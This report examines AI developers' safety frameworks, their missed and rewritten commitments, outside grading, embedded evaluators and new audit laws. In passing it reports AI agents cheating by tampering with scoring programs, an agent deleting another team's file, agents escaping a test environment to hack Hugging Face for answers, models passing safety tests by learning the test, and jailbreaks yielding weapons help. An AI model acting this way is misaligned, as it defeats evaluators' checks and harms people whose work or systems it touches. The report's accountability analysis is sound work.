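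The threshold was hard to apply in 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depended on who was judging.

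On 9 November, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first was about a single model and the second was about the company's research as a whole. But Zinner found no public announcement apart from the filing, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge the decision.

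Crossing the threshold calls for measures such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, but it does not automatically stop development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is unclear whether the threshold influenced that decision.

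### Missed and rewritten commitments

After the first year of its policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without first updating the policy.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to confirm the safety margin it had promised.

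Anthropic said that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing deadline to six months because short deadlines had led to rushed work, and it dropped the specific safety margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the company more likely to comply in future even if its testing got no faster or better. Outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it, so a company that admits its lapses can look worse than one that hides them.

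In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger was many users getting around a model's safeguards, not an employee stealing the model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

The largest change to Anthropic's framework came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures, but warns that it will often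 lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point about the wording, but it also means the promise was weakest under strong competition, when a pause would have set Anthropic back the most. The Bangladesh Accord reduced this problem by binding some 200 competing brands to the same rule.

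Anthropic's revisions have expanded some checks and narrowed others. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it cut the staff entitled to see complete risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the rewrite as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, found the new one clearer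 and better on the risks of using misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google's best-known lapse was publishing a report late. In 2023 it pledged to publish a report with each significant new model, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks after the launch.

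Developers sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions about their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It published this the day after reaching the conclusion. However, outsiders cannot count how often developers have decided borderline cases in their own favour.

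### What outside grades measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few systematic attempts to measure whether companies keep their promises. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over 50 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

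The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about its security would score zero, so the low scores are better evidence of secrecy than of weak security. Similarly, a Higg verifier would mark down a factory that had good practices but no records.

Other organisations grade the frameworks themselves. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries (Stelling and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored only 52 percent, so the scores are low partly because even the industry's best practices fall short of SaferAI's ideal.

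The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts uses public information and companies' survey answers to grade the companies in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The best grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

A safety policy's grade may not predict what a company will do, because the company can replace the policy. Anthropic earned SaferAI's top score in 2025 under a version of its policy that included the promise to pause, then dropped the promise in February 2026. The score may have been accurate when SaferAI gave it, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of what Anthropic would do under competitive pressure.

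### Comparing grades with how models behave

A better test would compare the grades with something that outsiders measure directly. One candidate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its measures include how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent, which had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, whereas a factory manager can read every Higg question in advance.

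The table covers four companies with both framework grades and published cheating rates.

| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
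| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 18% | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Of the four companies, the two with the best grades also have the lowest cheating rates, and their models had the seven lowest rates among the 20 tested. But even if grades and cheating were unrelated, the two best-graded companies would have the two lowest rates one time in six.

The two Google models are a bigger problem for the idea that good frameworks produce good behaviour. One cheated almost eight times as often as the other, and a grade for the company's framework cannot explain that difference because both models come from the same company. The difference probably has more to do with how Google trained each model or how capable each one is.

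The exact order of the best models may not mean much either. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and, according to Faisal, repeated each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs per model, and 0.8 percent would be a single run. The true number of runs is probably different, because some of the other published rates are not possible with exactly 125, but the gap between 0.8 and 4.1 percent could still be only a handful of runs.

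Even a strong correlation would not show that frameworks reduce cheating. A company with a large safety team can write a more thorough framework and train its models more carefully, just as the better Chinese employers were more likely to get SA8000 certificates. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophes, and none of the thresholds described above covers an agent that deletes a colleague's file.

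Cheating may still be relevant to catastrophic risk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an August finding by Anthropic researchers that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also says that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI now has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, so a low average does not mean that a company has avoided serious incidents.

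Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse are closer to what developers promise in their frameworks. They measure how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards gets help with weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The order again matches the grades, but with only two companies this would happen half the time by chance.

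Testers also define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts cases in which a model goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks the rules. It uses an automated monitor to find these cases and treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss some. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

### Too few companies and too few disasters

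The ideal test would be whether companies with better frameworks cause fewer catastrophes. So far, no catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe has happened, and only about a dozen companies have had a framework for long enough to study.

The absence of disasters is weak evidence that safety frameworks work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 12 companies has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good framework would halve that chance. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 70 percent if none of the companies has a good framework and 83 percent if all of them do, so that outcome is almost as likely without good frameworks as with them. Research on Responsible Care had the same problem because accidents were rare, even though the research covered far more sites.

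The 12 companies also provide less evidence than 12 unrelated ones would, because they copy parts of each other's frameworks, hire each other's staff and respond to the same competitors. A lottery like the one in Gujarat is hard to imagine, because no developer would let researchers decide at random how strict its safety rules should be.

Researchers can learn more from smaller, more frequent failures, such as late risk reports, safeguards that testers get past, and agents that escape a test environment. To compare companies, they would need every company to record these failures under the same definitions and to report even those that nobody outside had noticed.

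## Outside reviewers at AI companies

In 2026 several AI developers let outsiders examine some of their self-assessments. The reviewers found weaknesses, and their working terms improved during the year. But the companies still choose their reviewers and have a large say in what evidence the public sees.

A review METR published in May shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with that conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

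### How Anthropic ruled out automated research

Anthropic's argument had three steps:

1. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields, so it used AI research as an early indicator for all of them.
2. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was therefore very low.

Anthropic could no longer establish the second step with its usual tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

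Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

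This was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. Fifteen employees had put the chance below 50 percent, four of them only after Anthropic followed up.

METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements but the risk report omitted the word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR wrote two versions of its review, one covering the risk report as it stood on 27 April and one assuming that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and add "modest". These corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but don't make the survey better evidence.

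### Why the survey was weak evidence

METR's main complaint about the survey was that its lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 percent. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen that answer, giving Anthropic a unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

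The sample was also small, though METR considered this a lesser problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19 percent of the time.

The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its policy that called for stricter safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

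METR doubted that employees could judge the question accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them by 19 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much a model helps them.

Even with a better survey, the argument would have had a gap, because AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing researchers. It could, for example, write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans chose what to study. METR graded five of the report's main claims and agreed with four, but was uncertain about the fifth, that ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

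METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in the important fields, and people had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating one of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report.

Evidence from months of safe public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but the same method could have led it to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

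METR recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms. Anthropic's August report included such indicators, and METR used one to calculate the factor of 1.97 that put the company very close to its threshold. Anthropic may have intended to include them anyway, since it was already monitoring the pace of its progress in the spring.

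### What the companies could block in the spring

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not veto it or redact anything. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Even so, a reviewer that knows the company can block publication has a reason to soften its criticism. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

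Around the same time, METR ran a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies could veto the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed for "robust accountability". Before approving the use of its non-public information, a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

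Letting companies leave silently could create a selection effect like the one when weak factories stop reporting Higg scores. If a company left after METR privately told it about serious problems, readers would not know it had ever taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders cannot check.

METR was unusually open about how needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, but a buyer choosing between two factories would want the kind of comparison that METR avoided.

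### The terms in October and November

Anthropic and OpenAI both later agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish.

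A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Each assessor has its own agreement with OpenAI, so the table combines OpenAI's general terms with some that apply to only one assessor.

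| Term | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially, but it does pay one of them, Accenture | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR, less for other evaluators | Selected models, records and staff |
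| Scope | METR's risk assessments | A specific topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
| Delay | METR published its autumn assessment a week after its access ended | OpenAI can ask for time to fix problems first |
| Right to publish | METR can publish without a veto; others have more limited rights | Assessors can publish, but Transluce cannot report results about internal-only models |

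The biggest difference is in access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", the same phrase Anthropic used. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

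METR has a broader task at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

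OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. A short pilot may be a sensible way to begin, but readers of the first reports should not assume that the assessors could look wherever they wanted.

### Talking to employees

Access to staff matters because an assessor may not know which documents to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

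Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Still, an employee worried about a manager's decision may not want the company to know about the conversation. At Hansae Vietnam, investigators learned about forced overtime and dismissals by interviewing workers away from the factory. AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than garment workers, but they also have a lot to lose by upsetting their employer.

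Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the findings. The rule keeps gossip out of public reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement when no written record supports it.

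NPR also quoted Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak may hold a grudge, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two earlier outside investigations, and Transluce's description of its access supports his point.

### How redactions change a report

Redactions can prevent a reviewer from showing why its published conclusions are right. This happened in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had done most of this work before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

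Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interests, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But the same information would have helped outsiders judge whether METR was right.

They had good reason to want it, because the answer depended heavily on METR's judgement. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR's main analysis used a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on about 2, partly because of evidence that the public cannot see.

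Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Still, these terms were better than those of many social audits. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers of METR's report at least know where the gaps are. RINA, by contrast, has never released its audit report on Ali Enterprises.

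OpenAI's agreement with Transluce adds another protection. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. This lets the committee compare what Transluce found with what the public was told. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, unlike the pollution regulator that received audit reports in Gujarat.

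*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. It would be less justified for a finding that the company had broken its own rules, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

### Money and other ties

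The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, along with other terms, and false reports became much rarer. Embedded assessment has so far changed mainly who pays. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it and can decide not to invite it back.

An assessor that depends on a company for access can face much the same pressure as one that depends on it for fees. METR cannot study an unreleased model if the developer refuses. It has still criticised Anthropic repeatedly, including when Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism. That is good evidence that METR is not simply a friendly auditor, though the public cannot see what METR chose to leave out.

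Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Such ties can be harmful even though they are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand the technology often know each other.

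Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful for describing the evaluators' access, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can punish the bank.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. METR instead reviewed part of it under an arrangement with Anthropic itself.

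Payment remains an issue for some assessors. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the unit that does the evaluations may feel less secure. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an alarming report could hurt its other work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

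Among OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire least resembles an independent checker. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent inspection.

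### Too few reviewers, and limited tests

In its May review, METR acknowledged that it had not deeply investigated Anthropic's assumption that AI research would show warning signs before other fields, because it lacked the necessary knowledge of areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has since named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among its evaluators, which may help fill this gap.

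The review was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. METR received the non-public material on 6 March and delivered both versions of its review on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not apply to. Embedded assessors may be able to work faster because they can examine a model during training instead of waiting for a written report.

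Few people can do this work. METR has six employees inside Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Demand is about to grow because six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of December. If good reviewers are scarce, some companies may end up with inexperienced or lenient ones.

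Even a skilled reviewer lacks the reliable instruments that pollution inspectors have. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still too young for simple verification. She points out that a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass that test, and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove.

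Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigator. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. It would also require far fewer redactions than METR's November report contained.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point is sound. In Gujarat, a second team could expose an invented reading by measuring the same chimney, but no second team routinely repeats METR's work inside Anthropic.

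### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI developers can also have an outside auditor certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own procedures and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it gives a reason.

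Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates, which cover particular services. A customer therefore needs to check which products and activities a certificate covers before relying on it.

The certificate does not show that a model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on a model's dangerous capabilities and no minimum strength for its safeguards. Anthropic had been certified for about a year when it surveyed 16 of its employees about Opus 4.6. An auditor of the management system could have confirmed that Anthropic had a procedure for assessing risks, had made someone responsible for it, and had kept the results. Those checks would not have shown whether "below 50 percent" was a sensible lowest answer, or whether ruling out full automation was enough.

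Responsible Care certificates also covered management systems, and researchers found no clear evidence that they reduced pollution or accidents. An AI certificate could still help a business check, before buying software, whether the supplier keeps records and has someone in charge of complaints. But that is a small part of what METR was trying to find out.

Unlike METR, a certifier can withdraw its approval, for example if a developer stops assessing risks. But a developer might keep its certificate if it assessed the risks of a dangerous model, documented them carefully and released the model anyway. METR could publish a warning about that model but could not stop the release.

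## Rules and proposals on who checks AI developers

California already fines large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires an outsider to check whether developers comply. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

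### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protects model weights.

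One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must describe its approach but does not have to hire a third party. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and it can report that they were not involved at all. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

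Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and 0.002 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fine.

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to testing its models every three months and finishes one round three days late. Another commits to testing "regularly" and runs no tests for a year. The first has clearly broken its framework, but the Attorney General might struggle to prove that the second has. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

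The Attorney General would probably learn of most violations from employees. The law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't provide inspectors to check these summaries against the underlying evidence.

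*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone checking the evidence, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

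New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains nearly the same duty to publish and follow a framework. The final version omits the third-party audit provision in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York puts an office of its Department of Financial Services in charge of the law. The office can write rules and require more reporting. Large developers must share the office's costs, so New York will have a pooled source of money like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. However, the money is for administering the law, which does not mention auditors.

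The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to prepare. Developers will still choose their auditors, and the audits will cover only compliance, not whether the developers' safety frameworks are adequate.

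The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they meet those duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, follow it and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. The public version can be a summary, and they have to publish it only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

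The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. The evaluators test the model and do not necessarily check whether the company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues report that the code's third draft recommended that companies assess their own adherence.

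| Law | Framework | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Transparency, safety and reporting duties | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
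| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Signatories write and follow one, and sometimes publish a summary | Model tests, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can impose far larger fines than the states. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

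1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third layer may be broader than the Illinois audit, because an auditor who took the wording seriously would have to judge adequacy as well as compliance.

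The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
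| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The auditor may therefore start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The early start could be useful if the auditor criticises a weak draft. But each company could set standards that it already meets, and one company's minimum might be stricter than another's. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which could reduce these differences.

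The commitments leave out details that would determine how much an audit is worth. They do not set qualifications for the auditor, so a company could hire a firm that has never tested an advanced model. Stan points out that they also set no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the report two years later, and still have met its deadline.

The companies have not promised to publish the results either. The board committee will see the auditor's reports, but the public might learn only that an auditor exists. The companies also face no penalty for missing a deadline. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets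 deadline for external auditor*. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, was a contract that unions could enforce through arbitration.

State law might make some of these promises riskier to break. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company might violate that rule by announcing an audit it had not commissioned, but probably not by commissioning a superficial one.

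### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues work through many of the choices that the accord leaves open. They compare three versions of a review, from the cheapest to the most thorough:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
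| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and system logs |
| Public disclosure | That a review happened | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failures | No delays | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
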